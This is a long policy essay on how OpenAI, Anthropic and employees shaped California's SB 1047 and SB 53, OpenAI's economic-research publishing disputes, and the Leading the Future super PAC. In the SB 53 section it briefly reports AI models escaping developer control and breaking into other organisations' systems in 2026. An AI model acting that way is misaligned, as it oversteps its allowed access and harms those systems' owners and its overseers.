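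The rest of their letter dealt with law and politics. They argued that moving the headquarters to Texas wouldn't exempt the company, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California. They also noted that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act but had stayed. They called the federal measures Kwon had listed "woefully inadequate", because none would stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They had no special authority on this point, but later events have supported them. Kwon had relied partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five months later, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier safety.

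OpenAI told TechCrunch that the two had mischaracterised its position.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic wrote twice. Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, signed the first letter, on 23 July. Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as it stood but promised to if legislators made all of its proposed changes. Dempsey went through the bill almost clause by clause and proposed replacing its approach with three rules:

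1. Developers of the most expensive models must write and publish a safety protocol, but the state does not decide what goes in it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state acts mainly against companies that don't publish or carry out their protocol, or that make false statements about it.
3. If a catastrophe happens and a poor protocol materially contributed to it, the developer shares the liability, even when somebody else misused the model.

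Dempsey called the last rule the core of the proposal. Dempsey argued that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, a court wouldn't blame the manufacturer, because it had no realistic way to prevent the attack. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so in Dempsey's view it has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

Other requests seem to have come from testers. Dempsey wrote that a training run can last several months, so a developer can't list every test in reproducible detail before it starts. He also pointed out that one clause might prevent outsiders from testing a model that hadn't already been tested.

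Anthropic's request to abolish the Frontier Model Division is the easiest to trace in the bill's text. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, created the division within the Government Operations Agency to oversee developers' safety work. Anthropic objected partly because nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best. The company's leaders had spent months on their own Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Dempsey also wrote that the division would have wide latitude and no experience building frontier models, and might do damage "depending on its opinions or political agenda".

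Legislators removed the division in August. They moved some of its powers to the parent agency, which would issue non-binding guidance on protocols and binding requirements for auditors.

Anthropic had good technical grounds, and better evidence than almost anyone, for saying that best practices didn't exist. But its request was a political judgement. If nobody knows which safeguards work, a legislature could just as reasonably want a specialist body that revises its guidance every year. The choice depends on whether one trusts companies or officials more, and Anthropic was one of the companies. Its proposal for the cost and computing threshold that decides which models the law covers also favoured companies. It would have let the agency raise the threshold, exempting more models, but Anthropic did not propose a power to lower it.

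Dario Amodei signed the second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom, on the same day that Kwon wrote to Wiener. Anthropic (2024) now judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain. Amodei described the new text as about halfway between the original and what his company had asked for. Legislators had narrowed the state's power to act before any harm and tied a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol. They had kept the 72-hour deadline, the duty of cloud companies to identify customers, and the broad protection for whistleblowers, which Anthropic thought people could abuse.

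Unlike Kwon, Amodei discussed the danger at length. He told Newsom that, based on Anthropic's work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts, serious misuse could come in as little as one to three years. This was a good forecast for hacking, at least, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview 20 months later. Amodei partly agreed with Kwon about federal regulation. He wrote that national security might in theory be best handled in Washington, but that Congress probably wouldn't act in time and California could draw on federal guidance in the meantime.

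Anthropic gave the legislature something it could use to improve the bill. Saunders and Kokotajlo disliked some of the amendments but still compared Anthropic's conduct favorably with OpenAI's. But none of Anthropic's safety staff signed either letter, and outsiders can't tell which requests those staff made and which they only heard about.

### The employees' statement

On 9 September 2024, current and former employees of several AI companies published a statement supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms and adopt reasonable safeguards.

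Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 and cited a partial breakdown from the San Francisco Standard. Nineteen worked at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta, a total of 37 from companies opposing the bill. The breakdown doesn't cover Anthropic, whose co-founder Chris Olah signed, or the many former employees. Some signed anonymously, but neither report gives a number.

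Not everyone on the list was a safety researcher. Rob Keele ran the legal department at Elon Musk's xAI, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had already left Google. Because the signatories were self-selected, the list shows that there was dissent inside the companies but not how common it was. That matters less for the claim that the tests are feasible. If a few people who test models for a living say that companies can run these tests, legislators have good reason to believe them, whatever most of their colleagues think about California politics.

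Two years later, executives joined a similar effort. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Executives can support such a request more easily than a bill with audits and penalties. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind.

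### Which claims safety staff could contradict

The letters mix claims that testers can check with claims on which a tester is just another citizen.

| Claim | Who made it | What safety staff could add |
|---|---|---|
| Models may soon help people build biological weapons or attack computer networks | Anthropic, the employees' statement | Test results, though the date is still a forecast |
| Companies can test for severe harms and add reasonable safeguards | The employees' statement | Direct experience |
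| OpenAI released GPT-4 in India against its own rules | Saunders and Kokotajlo | First-hand knowledge and records |
| A 72-hour deadline would distract people dealing with an incident | Anthropic | Experience of past incidents |
| Federal agencies should handle national security risks | OpenAI | Some knowledge of which agencies can run the tests |
| Engineers and companies will leave California | OpenAI, quoting Lofgren | Their own plans |
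| Congress will not act in time | Anthropic, Saunders and Kokotajlo | Nothing special |

OpenAI's claims are mostly near the bottom. Its safety staff therefore had little to correct in the letter, and the 15 OpenAI employees who signed the statement didn't contradict Kwon on any facts. He had never denied that the risks were real or that companies could test for them.

OpenAI didn't tell the legislature whether it could do what the bill asked or how much work that would take, which was what its safety staff knew best. Its Preparedness team was already running tests of the kind the bill required. A paragraph from that team might have helped OpenAI's case, if it had shown that some requirement was unworkable, or hurt it. There is no public record of who drafted Kwon's letter or whether the team saw it, so this is weak evidence of displacement. Still, a policy department can keep safety staff's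 knowledge out of a debate without altering it, by arguing about other issues.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024), called the veto a setback. Newsom then convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53.

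OpenAI again argued about jurisdiction. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both, so the proposal would have required little more of it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the company among the supporters, alongside labour and civil society groups. It also lists late amendments that softened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and allowing companies to send their assessments of internally used models to the state confidentially instead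 of publishing them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

The law openly builds on company practice. Its findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe published safety frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established, but call the resulting reporting inconsistent and insufficient. Wiener said in a press release on the California State Senate's website that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". A large developer must now publish a framework on subjects that the companies' frameworks already covered in some form, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation and the security of unreleased model weights. A system card can serve as the report required with each new model if it contains the required information.

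SB 53 is close to the first two of the three rules that Dempsey had proposed on Anthropic's behalf. Companies write their own plans, and the state can punish them for not following the plans or for misleading the public about them. The law leaves out the third rule, which would have made companies financially liable. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models.

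Another of Anthropic's failed requests from 2024 reappeared in SB 53. Dempsey had asked for 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, citing the company's "experience deploying AI models" but giving no example. SB 1047 kept the 72-hour deadline. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours when somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The request drew on operational knowledge, which a company could have supported with a record of how long its past investigations took. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic's letter caused the change, since other companies presumably wanted more time too.

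OpenAI got a small part of what Lehane asked for. California may accept a federal rule in place of its own only for incident reports, and only if the federal rule is at least equivalent. Following the European code is not enough on its own.

A law modelled on company frameworks shares their main weakness, because it lets the company set the standard. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, SB 53 required it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but not to keep the promise.

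SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the frameworks, which allow weaker safeguards when competitors are less careful. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use that exclusion to argue that its model is harmless because a rival's model would give the same instructions.

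The definition of an incident is much weaker. One of the late amendments limited some categories to events that cause actual harm, so a model that escapes its developer's control counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably had no duty under this law to report it when their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

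The whistleblowing provisions may be the most useful ones for safety staff. According to the digest published by CalMatters, a large developer must offer a channel for employees to report a catastrophic danger anonymously inside the company. This gives a tester another place to take a warning that a policy department has softened. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) also emphasised the protection for people who disclose significant risks.

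### Research on how companies influence AI policy

Public letters are only a small part of lobbying, and the rest is hard to observe. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who had seen it firsthand. They were studying regulatory capture, in which an industry steers policy towards its own interests and against the public's. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe.

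Each interviewee looked at a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting, or shaping what the debate is about, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Influence over academics came up in 10, control of information in 9, and the prestige of technical experts and influence over the media in 7 each. Donations, which later became a much larger part of the industry's politics, came up in only 4.

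Several remarks from the interviews fit the California letters well. One interviewee thought that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's effectively set the agenda for regulation, and SB 53 supports that view. A former congressional staffer thought large companies may welcome this because their competitors then have to catch up. The staffer also said companies like to fight over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. That describes Dempsey's letter better than Kwon's, though the details in Dempsey's letter were also the most useful material any company sent.

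The ranking counts how many interviews mentioned a channel, which doesn't measure how much the channel changed any law. The researchers supplied the list of channels, and people tend to choose from the options they are given. The researchers also excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so nobody in the sample was writing such letters at the time. Wei and his co-authors acknowledge that their sample wasn't random and that they set aside influence that might benefit the public. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy had been captured, and they worried more about weak rules than about strict ones designed to keep out competitors.

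Later studies relied on counts instead of opinions. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that matched its list of 27 patterns of capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common narratives, and Kwon made it in his letter. But how often an argument appears in the news is weak evidence of its effect on legislators. A common, self-interested argument can also be right, so each version needs to be checked against evidence.

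Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources and a university nearly ten. Government bodies and civil society groups also cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

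Tran and colleagues found little sign in public comments that companies bury regulators in technical material, as is commonly feared, though private meetings may be different. They also found that trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the detailed argument to their trade associations. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, and other groups cited their own work at roughly the same rate.

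More citations don't make a comment more accurate or persuasive. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. However, former Environmental Protection Agency officials said in a survey that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

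The California letters fall outside Tran's federal collection, but their sources follow a similar pattern. Kwon cited politicians, federal initiatives and an opinion piece by his chief executive, but no research. Amodei linked to only one research paper, a preprint on private regulators co-written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Saunders and Kokotajlo, who no longer represented a company, cited a paper in *Science* by 25 researchers on the extreme risks of AI.

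## OpenAI's economic research under its global affairs chief

OpenAI employs economists to study its records of who uses ChatGPT and for what, and lobbyists to advise governments on unemployment. According to WIRED, both groups answer to the same executive. A lawmaker who doubts what the company says about biological weapons can ask a government laboratory to test the model, but claims about jobs are harder to check because some of the best evidence on how ChatGPT is changing work is in OpenAI's own records.

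Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has interviewed researchers at frontier developers off the record, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect mass job displacement within a few years. This suggests that people inside these companies take the danger seriously, though it reflects only the views of one reporter's acquaintances.

OpenAI's safety rules don't cover its economic research. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to report an alarming biology result when it launches a major model. OpenAI has made no such promise about an economist's finding that, for example, ChatGPT is putting junior accountants out of work, so whether such a finding is published depends largely on what the economist's managers want.

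### Lehane's department

Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, came to OpenAI from political campaigning. He worked in the Clinton White House, fought local housing rules for Airbnb, and helped the cryptocurrency industry defeat its critics in Congress. Lapowsky reports that Lehane advised Sam Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and joined the company a few months later. By August 2024 he had replaced Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, as head of global policy. A former employee told Lapowsky that Makanju had not moved willingly. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel.

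OpenAI's economists came from the research side of the company. Until October 2024, Pamela Mishkin's economics group belonged to Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team. On 22 October, the day before Brundage announced he was leaving, OpenAI (2024) named Ronnie Chatterji its first chief economist. It filed the announcement under "Global Affairs", among other headings, which suggests a link to that department from the start. Chatterji was to study AI's economic effects and make sure its benefits were widely distributed.

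Chatterji has experience in both research and politics. He was chief economist at the Commerce Department, worked in the White House, and won more than two million votes as a candidate for state treasurer of North Carolina in 2020, according to Stanford Data Science. He reports to Lehane, according to Gizmodo, which cited WIRED. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois credited Lehane with pushing to hire him. That could mean Lehane values economics, wanted a chief economist who understood politics, or both.

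Lehane has a public position on the questions the economists study. In April 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that the AI industry's job was to explain to people why AI "is going to be really good for them", and he dismissed both "doomers" and people who predict universal leisure. A month later he told Axios (2026) that bad politics could crush AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they create, as Alaska shares its oil revenue. He therefore doesn't deny that AI will cause disruption. But a department head who has to persuade the public that AI will be good for them has a reason to prefer some findings to others.

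The department has also proposed remedies. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, that suggested a 32-hour working week, higher corporate taxes, a public wealth fund and extra support for workers that would start automatically when job losses reached a set level. The automatic support would need the kind of measurement that OpenAI's economists do. OpenAI's June policy agenda, filed under "Global Affairs" (OpenAI, 2026), has a section on the workforce.

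OpenAI has since recruited Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's president, as chief corporate affairs officer, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*. She was to lead communications and report to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Lehane was still policy chief that week. In a memo about the 2028 election, he warned that supporting a moratorium on data centres could prove as damaging as voting for the Iraq war in 2002, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*.

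### Cunningham's complaint

Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, left OpenAI in September 2025. That December, WIRED reported that he had concluded it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. Four people told the magazine anonymously that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economics team, according to an excerpt of the story in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

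According to WIRED's sources, Cunningham told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Gizmodo gave a harsher version, in which Cunningham said the team was already pretty much an advocacy arm. WIRED's account leaves open the possibility that the team was still doing honest work.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in a Slack message. WIRED obtained a copy, so his response is better documented than the complaint. Kwon wrote that he wasn't telling people to avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI was "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution and that people expected it to take responsibility for the results, so it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems.

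Kwon is right that a company that puts people out of work owes them more than a paper about it, but his argument doesn't justify withholding the paper. If OpenAI's economists found that firms using ChatGPT were hiring 10% fewer customer service trainees, a community college could use the finding to change its courses before the next intake, even if OpenAI had no remedy. If OpenAI waited until it had a solution, another year of students would train for those jobs.

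OpenAI denied suppressing research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's analysis showed where disruptions might arise and where benefits were emerging. His statement is compatible with the four sources' accounts, since a team can add economists and subjects while its managers become more selective about what it publishes.

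The complaint may also have reflected wider changes at OpenAI. The Financial Times listed Cunningham among several people who had left as the company moved resources from exploratory research to ChatGPT, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. Several of those departures involved disputes over resources or research priorities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment.

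Lehane may have tightened OpenAI's control over publishing, but disputes about it began before he joined. In 2023, Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-authoring a paper that implicitly criticised the company, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage's 2024 complaint about publishing limits covered policy research in general.

Cunningham has said very little in public, and declined to comment to WIRED and later to Lapowsky. On his personal website, he describes himself as "ex-OpenAI" and lists talks at Yale, Chicago and the Bank of England in the three months after he left, but gives no reason for leaving. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he now works at METR, the outside evaluator, where he studies how to measure AI's abilities and models how AI might speed up its own development. METR relies on AI companies for access, which might make an employee cautious about criticising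 one of them, but that is speculation. So far, the charge rests on other people's descriptions of a private message.

### Five studies and a rule about solutions

More specific allegations followed in April 2026, when Sun wrote in The New York Times about OpenAI's research on AI's social effects. Kyle Saunders, in *What OpenAI Stopped Studying*, summarised the piece. (He is a social scientist with a newsletter, not the former OpenAI employee William Saunders.) Several people told Sun anonymously that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on five subjects:

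- AI's effects on the environment
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- the gap in use between cities and the countryside
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Sun's sources described a blunter rule, under which OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution.

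Lehane's distinction best fits the long-run forecasts. Nobody has much data on what AI will do to wages over twenty years, and Saunders accepts that reasonable researchers could refuse to make such forecasts. But the distinction is a poor defence of dropping the work on who uses ChatGPT, because counting urban and rural users is clearly applied economics. So is asking ChatGPT for career advice a few thousand times, while posing as students with different grades and backgrounds, to see which jobs it recommends.

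"Killed or sidelined" covers several different acts. A manager who turns down a proposal for lack of staff is doing ordinary management. If the manager stops a half-finished study because the early results look bad, the team loses a finding it was about to make, and if the study is complete, OpenAI is hiding a result. Saunders thinks Sun's reporting suggests that OpenAI produced internal forecasts and chose not to publish them, but treats the other four subjects as studies whose results nobody knows. It's hard to say how serious the charge is without knowing how far each project had progressed.

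If the sources are right that Lehane stopped the work over its subject or likely results, this is a clear case of displacement, because a political strategist would have decided what the company finds out about a risk instead of the economists who know how to study it. The evidence is stronger than a single leak, since two journalists reached similar conclusions four months apart and Lehane, when quoted, defended a preference rather than denying one. But the journalists may have relied on some of the same anonymous sources, and neither reported what Chatterji thought. As an economist and the team's manager, he could have agreed with some of these decisions on their merits.

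Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which has published unflattering findings, such as an experiment in which junior engineers using Claude worked little faster and understood their code less well. He adds that Anthropic's brand depends partly on publishing bad news and that the company has withheld other things. Anthropic has still attracted customers after publishing such results, so OpenAI doesn't need to withhold them to survive commercially.

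### What the economists have published

The charge can be partly tested against the published record. The best-known work from before the change is *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou, Mishkin and two co-authors released in March 2023. They estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. These figures measure exposure, meaning that a model could make a task much faster, and don't predict job losses. They were still alarming, and OpenAI published them. Later that year, Altman devoted a section of *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* to economic impacts.

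The largest early study under Chatterji was *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which he and Cunningham wrote with five others. It describes who uses the model and what they ask it for. It also reported that users, who were mostly male at first, had become roughly balanced by gender, so OpenAI was willing to publish on the gender gap when the news was good. The team also reported in late 2025 that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. This would help an employee who keeps the job, but an employer might use the saving to manage with seven people instead of eight.

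In April 2026 OpenAI's researchers addressed job losses more directly, arguing in a new paper that exposure alone can't show which jobs AI will automate, redesign or expand. In a column copied in QOSHE's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* (2026), the economist Michael Strain called the paper insightful. The argument corrects a weakness in the 2023 estimate, but it also serves the company's interests by making the 2023 numbers less frightening. The same month, Alex Martin Richmond, a labour economist on the team, gave a talk that OpenAI posted as *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026).

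The economists have published other work too, but the work described here is enough to show that OpenAI has not stopped publishing on job losses, as the strongest version of the charge claims. The record is consistent with the milder version that WIRED's sources gave. Between Chatterji's appointment and the WIRED story, the most prominent results were descriptive or favourable, and the paper on automation came after the criticism. But that paper came out only four months after the story, so the researchers may have started it before the criticism, and the order of events is weak evidence.

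A list of publications cannot establish whether OpenAI suppressed any research. One team could complete ten studies, eight with good news and two with bad, and publish them all. Another could complete twenty, half of them with bad news, and publish eight of the good ones and two of the bad. Their public records would look the same, although the second team would have withheld eight bad results. A study that a manager stops at the proposal stage leaves even less evidence.

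Saunders notes that pharmaceutical companies left failed drug trials unpublished for decades, until reforms forced them to disclose more. OpenAI could do something similar by posting a dated notice whenever its economists start a study, stating the question and the data they plan to use. Outsiders could then see which studies never appeared and ask why. Lehane could still refuse a proposal, but he couldn't stop a study already under way without outsiders being able to notice.

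OpenAI has instead brought in more outsiders. Its Economic Research Exchange invited proposals from outside economists until July 2026, and OpenAI said it would judge them partly on rigour and partly on fit with the programme's priorities. Academics such as Annie Liang of Northwestern University also join the team part-time to lead their own research, according to OpenAI. A professor with a permanent university post can complain about a blocked paper more safely than an employee can. But OpenAI could still block unwelcome findings if professors need its consent to publish, and it still chooses the programme's priorities.

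### A safety researcher becomes chief futurist

In February 2026 another researcher, Joshua Achiam, moved closer to the policy side. He had joined OpenAI more than eight years earlier to work on AI safety and had led Mission Alignment, the team that took over some of Brundage's projects. After disbanding that team, OpenAI used *The Prompt*, its global affairs department's newsletter aimed at Washington, to introduce him as chief futurist. An OpenAI spokesperson called the change a routine reorganisation and said the team's members were doing similar work elsewhere, according to Data Phoenix.

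In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam wrote that he would study how the world would change in response to AI, warn people early about what could go wrong, and help them see what could go right. He would work with Jason Pruet, a physicist who had spent his career in the national laboratories and the government. The announcement didn't say whom Achiam reported to, and Data Phoenix noted that it was unclear whether he would lead a team. The choice of newsletter is a hint that he worked closely with Lehane's department, but doesn't establish that he belonged to it.

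The newsletter also introduced the first paper from his new role, on how AI could change international security. His co-authors were Pruet, Jonathan Reiber and Makanju, whom Lehane had replaced as head of policy. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, summarised their argument that experts' wide disagreement about how fast AI will advance is itself a danger, because governments may miscalculate. Baker concluded that states which wait for firmer evidence may lose time to competitors that are already learning to use AI. This is a respectable view of security, and it also suits OpenAI, which sells AI to governments.

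In this case a policy employee took a researcher's argument to officials, which can strengthen it. But the argument was about world politics, and Achiam had no test results that anyone could have softened. His old post dealt with whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission, and he had publicly criticised the company in 2025. As a futurist writing about the balance of power between states, he has less occasion to criticise it.

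Achiam held the new post for about five months. In July 2026 he told staff that he was leaving and that no single incident was the cause, according to AINauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. He planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major companies. Sandhini Agarwal, who had co-led the GPT-4 system card, left the same month. By mid-August OpenAI had also lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

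## The dispute inside OpenAI over the super PAC Leading the Future

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of Mission Alignment, publicly criticised the company's political tactics nine months before he left. OpenAI had been sending subpoenas to small advocacy groups that opposed some of its plans. In 2026 other employees made a related complaint about Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund.

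### The subpoenas of 2025

Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety bill, and had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin waited until the bill became law, then in October accused OpenAI on X of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

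Accounts differ on what OpenAI wanted from him. According to Goldman, it asked for all his private communications about SB 53. Lapowsky describes a narrower request for documents on his communications with Musk, including any about the bill. A court might well care whether Musk was secretly directing a group that had filed a brief on his side, but it's much harder to see why it would need a nonprofit's general correspondence about a state bill.

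Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. He said he would in effect have to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. The Decoder reported that he was suspicious of the timing because officials in California and Delaware were about to decide whether to approve the plan.

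Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He wrote that Encode had taken Musk's side without fully disclosing who funded it, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with a competitor. He called subpoenas a standard way of gathering information in a lawsuit. Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and refused to hand over any documents. OpenAI later told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Chris Lehane, was in charge of such requests.

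Achiam accepted that Musk was "out to get us". But he wrote, in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that the tactics didn't seem great. He thought OpenAI had many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53, and that it should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He kept his post until OpenAI disbanded his team four months later, and nobody has shown that the disbanding was connected to his criticism.

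### What Leading the Future campaigned for

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise unlimited money from people, companies and unions. It can spend the money on advertisements for or against candidates but can't give it to their campaigns or coordinate with them. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised, mainly by Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It works through one affiliate in Democratic races and another in Republican ones. A third affiliate, the nonprofit Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors.

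The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) describes Fairshake's strategy as paying for advertisements against politicians who opposed cryptocurrency, which other politicians would presumably notice.

In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the super PAC has also opposed candidates who want stricter AI regulation or moratoriums on data centres. Leading the Future says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation. Its position on state laws was close to OpenAI's at the time. Fortune (2025) noted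 that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported a proposed ten-year ban on new state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember running for Congress and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. The super PAC announced its opposition more than a year before the election, and Bores told Lapowsky that the aim was to scare other legislators. One of its attacks, unrelated to AI, accused him of helping to deport immigrants because he had once worked at Palantir, a data company with a contract from the immigration enforcement agency. Bores has said he left Palantir over that contract. A co-founder of Palantir was also a donor to the super PAC.

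*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores, while groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary by just over 4,000 votes. The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory for the super PAC because its campaign had turned a little-noticed local race into national news about AI.

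### The Brockmans' money and Lehane's advice

Leading the Future said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Each of them gave it $12.5 million in 2025, according to federal records, which completed the first half. The couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reports a total of $50 million, but its figure combines what the couple had already given to the two groups.

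An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged to Transformer that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" but said he has no current involvement (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). The Wall Street Journal also reported that he took part in early conversations about founding the super PAC, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Lehane has said that he advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way".

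Critics attribute a larger role to Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, calls the super PAC his brainchild, and Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says he set it up. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe he chose Josh Vlasto, one of the two operatives who run it. It also reported that neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this, though the lack of a denial is weak evidence. The better sources establish that Lehane gave advice at the start, but not that he founded the group or has directed it since.

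### From complaints to Brockman's message

In May 2026, employees pressed Lehane about Leading the Future at a meeting that one of them described to Transformer as tense. They wanted OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, and some also objected to the company's own policy positions.

On 28 May Build American AI, a group tied to Leading the Future, said it supported an Illinois AI safety bill but criticised the requirement for outside audits of frontier models, warning that audits could become "politicized or ineffective". OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois approach that month, so an official could hear one view of audits from OpenAI and a more sceptical one from Build American AI. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said publicly the same day that the money for Leading the Future had come from him and his wife, not the company.

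According to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal Slack messages, Kwon showed employees a preview of OpenAI's policy statement on 1 June. In the published version, OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate, and that its employees were free to donate or give political advice in their personal capacities. It also said that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It printed one sentence in bold: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

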